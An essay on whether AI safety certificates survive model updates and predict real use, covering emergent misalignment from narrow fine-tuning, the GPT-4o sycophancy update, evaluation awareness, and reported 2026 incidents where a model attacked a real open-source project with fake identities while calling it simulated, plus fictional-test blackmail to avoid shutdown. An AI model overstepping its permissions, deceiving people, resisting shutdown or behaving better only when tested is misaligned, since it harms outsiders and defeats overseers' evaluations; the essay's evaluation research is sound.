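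Some of the apparent harm came from the automatic judge. Models trained on multiple-choice questions had begun to answer everything with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. Replying "B" to a request for bomb-making instructions is a malfunction, but it gives no help in making a bomb. Even when the answers made sense, a judge that checked for harmful content and one that checked for refusals gave results that did not agree.

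A certification body that retests a fine-tuned model should read some of the answers, and it may also need to test more than one copy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, calls for several rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation. Few customers will run several rounds. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 published models derived from four small open ones, and anyone can reuse them without repeating the original safety training.

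### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model to do one narrow task badly can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans, and gave violent or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers never intended, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

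The team then varied the training data. Models did not behave this way when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. If so, an assessor can learn very little about an update's effect on behavior from a change plan that describes the training data only as "6,000 coding exercises".

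The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a laboratory that tested only refusals could have passed them. Some models misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger, and others did so more often when asked to format their answers like code. A certifier who asked only ordinary questions could easily miss both behaviors.

Most customers won't train a model on deliberately flawed code. The 20 per cent figure also comes from questions chosen to reveal the problem, so it isn't a failure rate for everyday use. But other teams have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical, legal and car maintenance advice, which a careless company might well have in its files. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its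 rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

Reading the new training data would not always reveal the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, although a reviewer would have seen only numbers.

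Developers may be able to stop narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to this misbehaviour. When the researchers blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. A change plan could require such a block, which would limit updates much better than a description of the data. But the block worked against only one kind of failure, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has broad effects.

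### When good behaviour carries over

Updates can also improve behaviour well beyond the cases a developer trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault in its Claude models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of trials. The team trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and adding more examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. The team then tried conversations in which an AI advised a user facing a moral dilemma. These worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, though they were much less similar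 to the test.

Training on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas training on advice improved both the score and the audit results. Two updates could therefore earn the same score on a certification test even if only one made the model better behaved in general. The certification body should ask whether the developer trained on anything resembling the test, and keep a second test of a different kind.

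Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether improvements survive later training. They trained small Claude models on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, then trained them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The models still behaved better than one that had not seen the documents. This is encouraging, but the later training was also aimed at making the models harmless, so the result doesn't show that good behaviour would survive three months of training on sales calls.

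An update's effect also depends on the model that receives it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models developed different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A company therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning procedure that was safe on one release of a language model will be safe on the next.

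### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

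According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's automated tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the good results and released it. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

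The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess planned changes in combination to catch this kind of interaction.

Requiring a retest after every update would not have caught the flattery in OpenAI's update, because the retest would have used the same tests. Requiring developers to report only important changes might also have failed, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A certification scheme could have caught the problem by letting experienced testers hold back a release when they think something is wrong but can't yet say exactly what. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements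 block a launch and to add tests for flattery. Those tests should catch flattery if it recurs, but a later update may have a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

### Checking which version is running

All this assumes that someone outside the company knows an update has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. All nine gave their models versioned names and seven published safety figures, but none let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten successive releases over nineteen months.

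If the hospital holds the model's files, it can easily check them by comparing their hash with the one on the certificate. It should check the threshold and other settings the same way. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each deployed model by a hash, so other hosts could presumably do so too. The hospital would still have to trust the host to run the files that the hash identifies.

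When a model runs on someone else's computers, a laboratory can test for changes by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects about ten answers from each source to each of 25 prompts. It then checks whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do. In simulations, it caught a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of tests on unaltered models. A hospital that ran it every week could expect two or three false alarms a year. If repeated tests are independent, two in a row would both miss a typical alteration about one time in twenty.

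Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the files Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Even with prompts from Wikipedia, the test could also detect that a model had been briefly fine-tuned on code, which is further evidence that fine-tuning on one subject changes how a model responds on others.

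If a service reveals the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, the check can be cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and compare the probabilities for the first piece of the reply over time. Across 290 altered models, the method gave an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one about 91.5 per cent of the time. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. In more than four months of monitoring 189 services, the team found 37 suspected changes, though no provider confirmed any of them. Only 23 per cent of the services the team could reach on one large marketplace revealed these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the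 text of the replies. It looks for prompts where two replies are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which is more likely.

A certification body could use any of these methods on a closed model if it saved a set of the model's answers on the day of certification. It would need the developer's permission, since six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict such testing or could be read as restricting it. An alarm would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was a new safety fault or a new graphics chip.

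In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) show how often harmless-looking details can change. OpenAI attaches a code to some replies to identify the setup that produced them. Over two months, they collected 69,600 of these codes under six model names. The most stable name, a dated version that customers expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. A certificate that lapsed with every new code would therefore expire almost immediately. The codes may change far more often than the behaviour does, since Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services in 2025.

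A provider that recognises the test prompts can defeat these statistical checks by making the new version answer them as the old one did. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The model runs in a protected area of a chip, which records the model files and settings it has loaded and signs each reply with a key tied to that record. If the provider changes either, the certification body can see that the record no longer matches the certificate. Ristea and Mavroudis give no error rates for this method. It needs suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation, and it still relies on trusting the provider to set it up correctly.

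### What the evidence does to the five views

For language models, the evidence supports certifying a single version. A good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even when the developer meant to change something other than the tested behavior. But a certificate tied to a version is useful only if the buyer can tell which version is running. Buyers can do this for the triage model on the hospital's own computers, but not yet for most hosted models.

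Change plans are weakest for language models. The plan for the triage model works because the model has one job, and 4,000 X-rays can cover the mistakes that matter most. A plan for a hospital's chat assistant would have to name the starting model and test subjects the update wasn't meant to change, with some new questions each time. Blocking harmful patterns during training might eventually make such a plan much stronger. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers also run automatic tests on each update before adopting it, which they can do if the developer lets them wait.

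The GPT-4o case partly supports certifying the organisation. OpenAI had a review process that an auditor could have followed step by step, and it still released the faulty update. But it noticed the fault within days, restored the old version and published an account of its mistakes. A certificate for the company could honestly have covered that response, but not the quality of the next release.

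A measured failure rate applies only to the version that was tested, but much of the work behind it can be reused after an update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that assessors can often keep the definition of the task, the scoring rules and the evidence about unchanged parts of the system, but that they need new evidence about what the updated model produces. The triage company therefore needs new scores from the laboratory, but it does not need to justify again what counts as a collapsed lung.

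This evidence best supports sceptics of a safety mark for general-purpose models. The model trained on insecure code kept refusing harmful requests while its behaviour changed elsewhere, so repeating only the refusal tests could miss such a change. A general-purpose model has too many other uses to retest them all after every update.

### How large a change needs a retest

Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation after large changes in ability or refusals, and updated documents after smaller ones. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, because nobody has measured where they should lie. The European Commission has suggested using a computing power threshold to decide when fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, but computing power may be a poor guide to danger. Researchers have produced broad misbehaviour by training some of the smallest possible additions to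 a model. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, models given the same amount of training on either secure or insecure code began to diverge after about 40 steps.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built 58 altered versions of a model, with fine-tuning that ranges from one step to 512, and used them to study whether outsiders could detect a change. An experiment with a similar set could settle whether a certified result survives an update.

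The researchers would take perhaps twenty models and give each one updates of many sizes. Some updates would use harmless data, some would use well-meant data with mistakes in it, and some would combine several improvements, as OpenAI did. The researchers would pair each update of the last two kinds with a harmless one of the same size, and repeat the training several times to allow for chance. Before and after every update, one laboratory would run the certification tests, a second would run tests the first had never seen, and experienced people would talk to the model and report anything odd.

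The team would also record everything that is easy to measure, such as the number of training steps, the shift in next-word probabilities and the drift on a fixed set of requests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the team would record that activity too. The aim is to find a measure that distinguishes updates that preserved the certified result from those that did not. The team would set the threshold on half of the models and test it on the other half.

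The arithmetic for failure rates then applies, with each update as one test case. Suppose the certification body draws 59 new updates at random from developers' real updates below the threshold, and the result survives all of them. The body can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of such updates spoil the result. Collecting the updates would be the hardest part, because developers would have to hand over the failed ones as well as those they released.

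An update's size alone probably won't work as a threshold. Drift on a broad set of requests looks more promising, though it will miss any change in behaviour that those requests don't trigger. If no simple measure works, every update to a certified language model will need a full retest. The triage company doesn't need a threshold, because its change plan already requires retesting every version.

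## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

Retesting every version of the triage model shows whether version 3.2 does as well in the laboratory as version 3.1 did. But the hospital is paying for performance in the emergency department, and retesting doesn't show whether either version does as well there as in the laboratory.

A good test score can mislead for two reasons. A hospital using the system may have patients, machines or habits that the tests didn't cover. Or the system may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. A wider range of test cases helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second, because the system may recognise the new cases as tests too.

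### Good scores that fail at the next hospital

Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, also sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and checked the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

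In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 843 of these and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so staff would have had to check about eight patients for every real case.

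Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before relying on it, but tuning the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and can't raise the area under the curve. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found a likelier explanation by looking at when the model gave its scores. It seemed to do well over a whole stay, but on scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, just as the triage model's came from detecting drains.

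What could Epic's sample support? For the three health systems, 405,000 encounters were plenty. But a claim about new hospitals depends on how many hospitals the testers tried. Suppose a model meets its target at every one of *n* hospitals drawn at random, with enough patients at each to be sure. The formula for clean tests then applies, with hospitals in place of cases:

| Hospitals tested, all meeting the target | What the result supports, at 95 per cent confidence |
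|---|---|
| 3 | At most 63 per cent of hospitals would fall short |
| 10 | At most 26 per cent |
| 59 | At most 5 per cent |

Another million patients from the same three health systems would not improve the first row of the table. The table also shows a weakness in the triage model's failure-rate certificate. A sample of 1,000 collapsed lungs from two hundred hospitals contains about five from each, so "misses at most 5.2 per cent" is an average across hospitals. The model could miss 15 per cent at the hospital that buys it.

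Products that do the same task as the triage model vary a good deal in performance at new sites. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial products on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals, and the products found between 63 and 90 per cent of the collapsed lungs. Approval is often based on weaker evidence than this. Windecker and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) reviewed the public summaries of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 56 per cent of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24 per cent stated that none had been done. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave separate results for men and women.

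With language models, a change of setting can reverse a result. Anthropic has used conversations between two copies of a Claude model to measure how readily the copies drift into spiritual talk. Opus 4.5 scored 5 per cent in those conversations. In *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, Korpman (2026) found that the same model scored 98 per cent when a single copy talked to itself.

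### Volkswagen and the emissions test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software tracked the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

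Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving the cars with onboard instruments that measured their emissions. The same Volkswagens met the limits in the laboratory, but one of them emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit on the road. The researchers published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 what the software did.

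Regulators then made the test harder to recognise. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would also test cars under ordinary driving conditions, and would not tell manufacturers which ones. The European Union had already been preparing a road test, and from September 2017 new types of car had to pass it with instruments on board. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but a car can hardly limit its emission controls to the test when the test is a drive on a public road.

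A dishonest triage company could easily cheat a certification test as Volkswagen did. A laboratory might send the model 4,000 X-rays in an hour, while a hospital sends a few dozen, so software could count the images and switch to a slower, more accurate model when they arrived too fast. An auditor can catch this by secretly drawing test cases from live use. Unlike Volkswagen's switch, which engineers wrote on purpose, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary work can develop during training without anyone at the company intending it.

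### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is common in current models and seems to be growing. Anthropic audits its models by putting them through simulated situations and examining their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) drew attention to the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit records, investigators found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a particular choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. A buyer would need to know how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, but Anthropic did not estimate either.

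A laboratory that can read only what a model writes will miss most signs that the model knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the earlier Mythos Preview, gives figures from the report's audit. Clear signs of awareness appeared in 7.6 per cent of conversation turns, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In about six out of seven of the clear cases, the model wrote nothing about being tested.

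A model's awareness that it is in a test can distort the results in either direction, even within the same hour. The test overstates the danger if the model does things it would not do in real use because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt. If the model realises that its conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger.

Researchers can measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by adding or removing that awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming task that encouraged cheating, and in half the trials added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of trials without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell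 from 34 to 7 per cent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds up, a certifier whose tests are recognisable as tests would report a cheating rate for Fable 5.2 about five times too low.

Removing a model's awareness of being tested is harder, because the researcher has to weaken a pattern inside the model. Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to write code in one style under test and another in ordinary use. When they weakened the pattern, the model wrote code in its ordinary style even though the prompt still contained the signal for a test. Anthropic did something similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the model misbehaved moderately more often in some tests. So awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour under test.

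### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked several models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off their developers' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

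Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the worst run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended approach. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 turned to an open-source project whose developers were not involved in the test. It submitted harmful code and used invented identities to press the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused after an outside developer warned them. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

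Nothing in the tests before release had marked Mythos 5 as unusual. Anthropic had rated its behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. After the incident, AISI built 100 simulated exercises that offered similar temptations. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Opus 4.8.

By then, Anthropic had found four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that should have been offline. One of them also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

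That looks like the first kind of failure. The auditors had missed a situation, as Epic had missed Michigan. There is little sign that Mythos 5 had behaved better because it was being audited. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's own report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of the simulated runs.

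Mythos 5 did often write that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this. In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. AISI's experiments support that conclusion. The model had resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but when left to continue the task, it attacked every time. It still attacked in 3 of 25 trials when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to.

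Five other models showed a similar but usually smaller gap between their answers and their actions. A certifier who asks an agent questions about right and wrong is therefore not testing how the agent acts.

### Why newer models attacked less often

Both organisations then tried newer models, and the rates fell sharply. When Anthropic replayed the incident from early on, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays and newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny. AISI's simulated exercises gave these results:

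| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
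| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. A certificate that printed only the rate would make GPT-5.5 look as restrained as Opus 5.5.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the fall with Opus 5.5, and Brinsa adds that the company doubts the model's awareness of being tested explains it. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. In September it reported that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in that training.

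Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models recognised the exercise as an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, both while working and when asked afterwards.

The two readings are compatible, since training could have made the models both better behaved and quicker to spot a test. But a certifier can't yet say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. In the replication Anthropic reported in September, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. In AISI's exercises, the same two models attempted an attack in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. The two tests counted somewhat different actions, but the gap is so wide that neither figure is a safe estimate of what the models would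 do in ordinary work.

AISI's caution is the right default for a certificate, because anyone who claims that a test result carries over to use should have to show it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the incidents as a reason for raising the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

A model's awareness that it is being tested casts doubt on a good result, but it shouldn't excuse a bad one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. That seems hard to dispute after Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing him as a simulation.

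### Field data, surprise checks and narrower scope

The obvious remedy is to observe systems in use, as the triage model's monitor does using the radiologists' reports. Michigan would have learned more about Epic's model from running a new version in the background for a few months than from another large study done elsewhere.

Misconduct is difficult to find in the longer records that agents leave. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of its security tests and missed one of the four incidents. The second began with about 481 million records, mostly from testing and training, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It found all four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation were persuasive. A monitor for certification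 should check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

Lists of reported incidents are weaker evidence still. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study that collected nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, with a fivefold rise over the period. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many agents were in use. But the lists are a good source of situations to test, which Anthropic's auditors had lacked. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argues for releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and fresh authorisation at each stage. This would at least limit the number of people exposed to a fault while data are being collected.

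UL's unannounced checks worked because factories did not expect them. A check on an AI system must surprise the developer too, but it must also be hard for the model to distinguish from real use. A laboratory can keep the date and questions secret from the developer and still produce an exercise that any recent model immediately identifies as a test. It would do better to start from real past tasks, keeping their ordinary file names and half-finished notes.

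But realistic tests can harm outsiders. AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. This exposed conduct that Anthropic's audits had missed, but a stranger had to fend off the attack. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute has since tightened its controls. It was right to do so, but models may find sealed and simulated tests easier to recognise. In 89 per cent of runs in AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. Road tests of cars don't force this choice between realism and safety, because a car on test is no more dangerous than any other car.

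An outside body also needs access to the model. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, and AISI had no power to require it.

Narrowing the certificate's scope is less ambitious and probably more useful for now. If safety depends largely on how people use a model, permitting fewer uses leaves fewer situations untested. A hospital's email agent that can write only to addresses in patients' files cannot send unwanted email to a software developer. The mail server enforces this limit whether or not the model recognises a test, so a laboratory's result for the server should carry over to the hospital better than its result for the model. The limit works only if it is switched on. Anthropic's incidents happened because of a configuration error in a test that should have had no internet access. The certifier should therefore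 check the limit in the hospital's own installation, and again later.

### Experiments that would settle the question

An experiment could resolve the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Researchers would rerun AISI's 100 exercises on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 while weakening the internal patterns linked to being tested. They would also weaken random patterns of the same size, in case any interference makes a model reckless. If Mythos 5.1 still attempted an attack in less than 1 per cent of runs, the low rate would be mostly due to its training. A rise towards Mythos 5's 60 per cent would mean that the low rate had depended on the model noticing the test.

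A null result would be convincing only if the method removes the model's awareness of being tested. To check this, the researchers should first train a copy of each model to behave differently under test in some harmless way, as Hua, Qin and colleagues did, and show that their method brings out the hidden behaviour. Only Anthropic has access to the internals of these models, so AISI would need its help. Anyone could start today on a model with downloadable weights.

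That would explain one drop in one kind of misconduct. To learn whether test results generally predict behaviour in use, laboratories would have to make predictions and check them. Before each release, a laboratory would record how often it expected the system to fail in a named use. Three months later, an auditor who had not seen the forecast would count the failures in a random sample of records from that use. Measuring rare failures would take thousands of records.

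After twenty or thirty releases, the laboratory would know how far off its forecasts tend to be. If failures in use had almost never exceeded twice the forecast, a certifier could double the test figure and print the result. Sceptics say nobody has such a way to convert test scores into behaviour in use. The conversion would need redoing whenever a new generation of models got better at recognising tests. The triage company could begin with its next quarterly release. For agents, somebody first has to agree with the customers on who may read the records.

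## Whether buyers read marks correctly and certifiers can refuse them

Suppose the triage company holds an accurate certificate that names version 3.1, its use, its measured miss rate and an expiry date. The sales team reduces it to a badge on a web page, and a hospital administrator glances at the badge before a budget meeting. The company also pays the certification body, which wants its business again next year. Even after honest testing, buyers may read more into the badge than the certificate contains, and the certification body may find it too expensive to refuse certification.

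### How people read a label

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in an AI system from 0 to 100. They then told the participants that the system had earned the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark for digital services, and asked again. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones such as music recommendations.

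The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, including things like encrypting data and keeping the service running. None covers how often the AI is right, so someone who trusted the medical system more because of the label had learned nothing about how accurate its diagnoses were. In separate interviews with 12 people, one asked for a criterion showing that the AI gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

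The interviewers also checked whether people understood the label's headings as intended. Eleven of the 12 understood "security" roughly as officially defined, but only two did so for "fair user interaction", which forbids practices such as setting different prices based on users' data.

Everyone in the survey rated the system both without and with the label, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beyond Black Boxes* by randomly choosing who saw a label. In their largest experiment, 846 people, nearly all in the UK, rated fictional AI systems on seven-point scales. The average rating for competence was 5.1 with a label and 4.3 without one. The label raised ratings about as much for a system that screens job applicants as for one that recommends songs.

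The participants knew nothing about how well the systems worked, because the systems didn't exist. In an earlier experiment, trust rose further when the badge listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, although it gave no results for any of them. A long list of admirable properties, like the one in UL Solutions' launch announcement, may therefore increase buyers' trust without giving them anything to check.

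Labels also lowered ratings of unlabelled systems. People who rated a labelled system scored an unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower on competence than people who had seen no labels did. A good company that declines to buy a mark may lose customers to a worse one that has it, so companies may feel they have to buy marks whatever the marks are worth.

Studies disagree on whether labels raise trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews the conflicting results, including a 2024 experiment in which AI certificates had no effect. A 2020 study suggests one explanation, that a label helps when people distrust a system but adds nothing once they think it is trustworthy enough.

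Printing a certificate's limits next to the badge may not change how people use the system, because people can believe a warning without acting on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust in the system by less than a fifth of the typical spread in people's ratings, and did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A radiologist may likewise know that the certificate excludes children and still follow the ranking when a child's X-ray appears.

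Older marks have similar problems. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has long complained that shoppers mistake the CE marking for a sign of independent testing. When Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed American internet users in 2005, only a quarter knew that a website with a privacy policy could still share their data with other companies.

The certification industry's own surveys measure whether people want a mark, not whether they read it correctly. TÜV-Verband surveyed 1,009 people in 2026, and 73 per cent called voluntary AI certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* reports that 79 per cent of Germans fear incalculable risks from AI, which suggests a large market for reassurance. BSI has also commissioned a poll. TÜV-Verband's members and BSI sell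 AI certification, so they have an interest in the answers, but even a neutral survey of this kind would have the same limit. In the Swiss study, 81 per cent preferred an AI with the label, while only 55 per cent thought the label addressed their concerns.

### What certified companies may say

Most rules on marks deal with false claims. EU consumer law bans sellers from displaying a quality mark without permission and from claiming an approval that they never received or whose terms they do not meet. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires certifiers to control how clients use their marks and to act against misleading use. Clients must agree to keep their claims within the certificate's scope and to stop advertising the certificate once it ends.

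The badge on the triage company's sales page could satisfy all these rules and still mislead. EU consumer law covers some such cases, because it treats a seller's claim as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even when the facts are correct. A hospital isn't a consumer, but a separate directive protects businesses from misleading advertising. Someone would still have to bring a case and show how buyers read the badge, which is a good reason to run more experiments like those of de Almeida and colleagues.

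Since September 2026, the EU has required sustainability labels to come from a public authority or be based on a certification scheme. The rule doesn't cover "safe AI" badges, so a company may still design its own if the badge isn't otherwise misleading.

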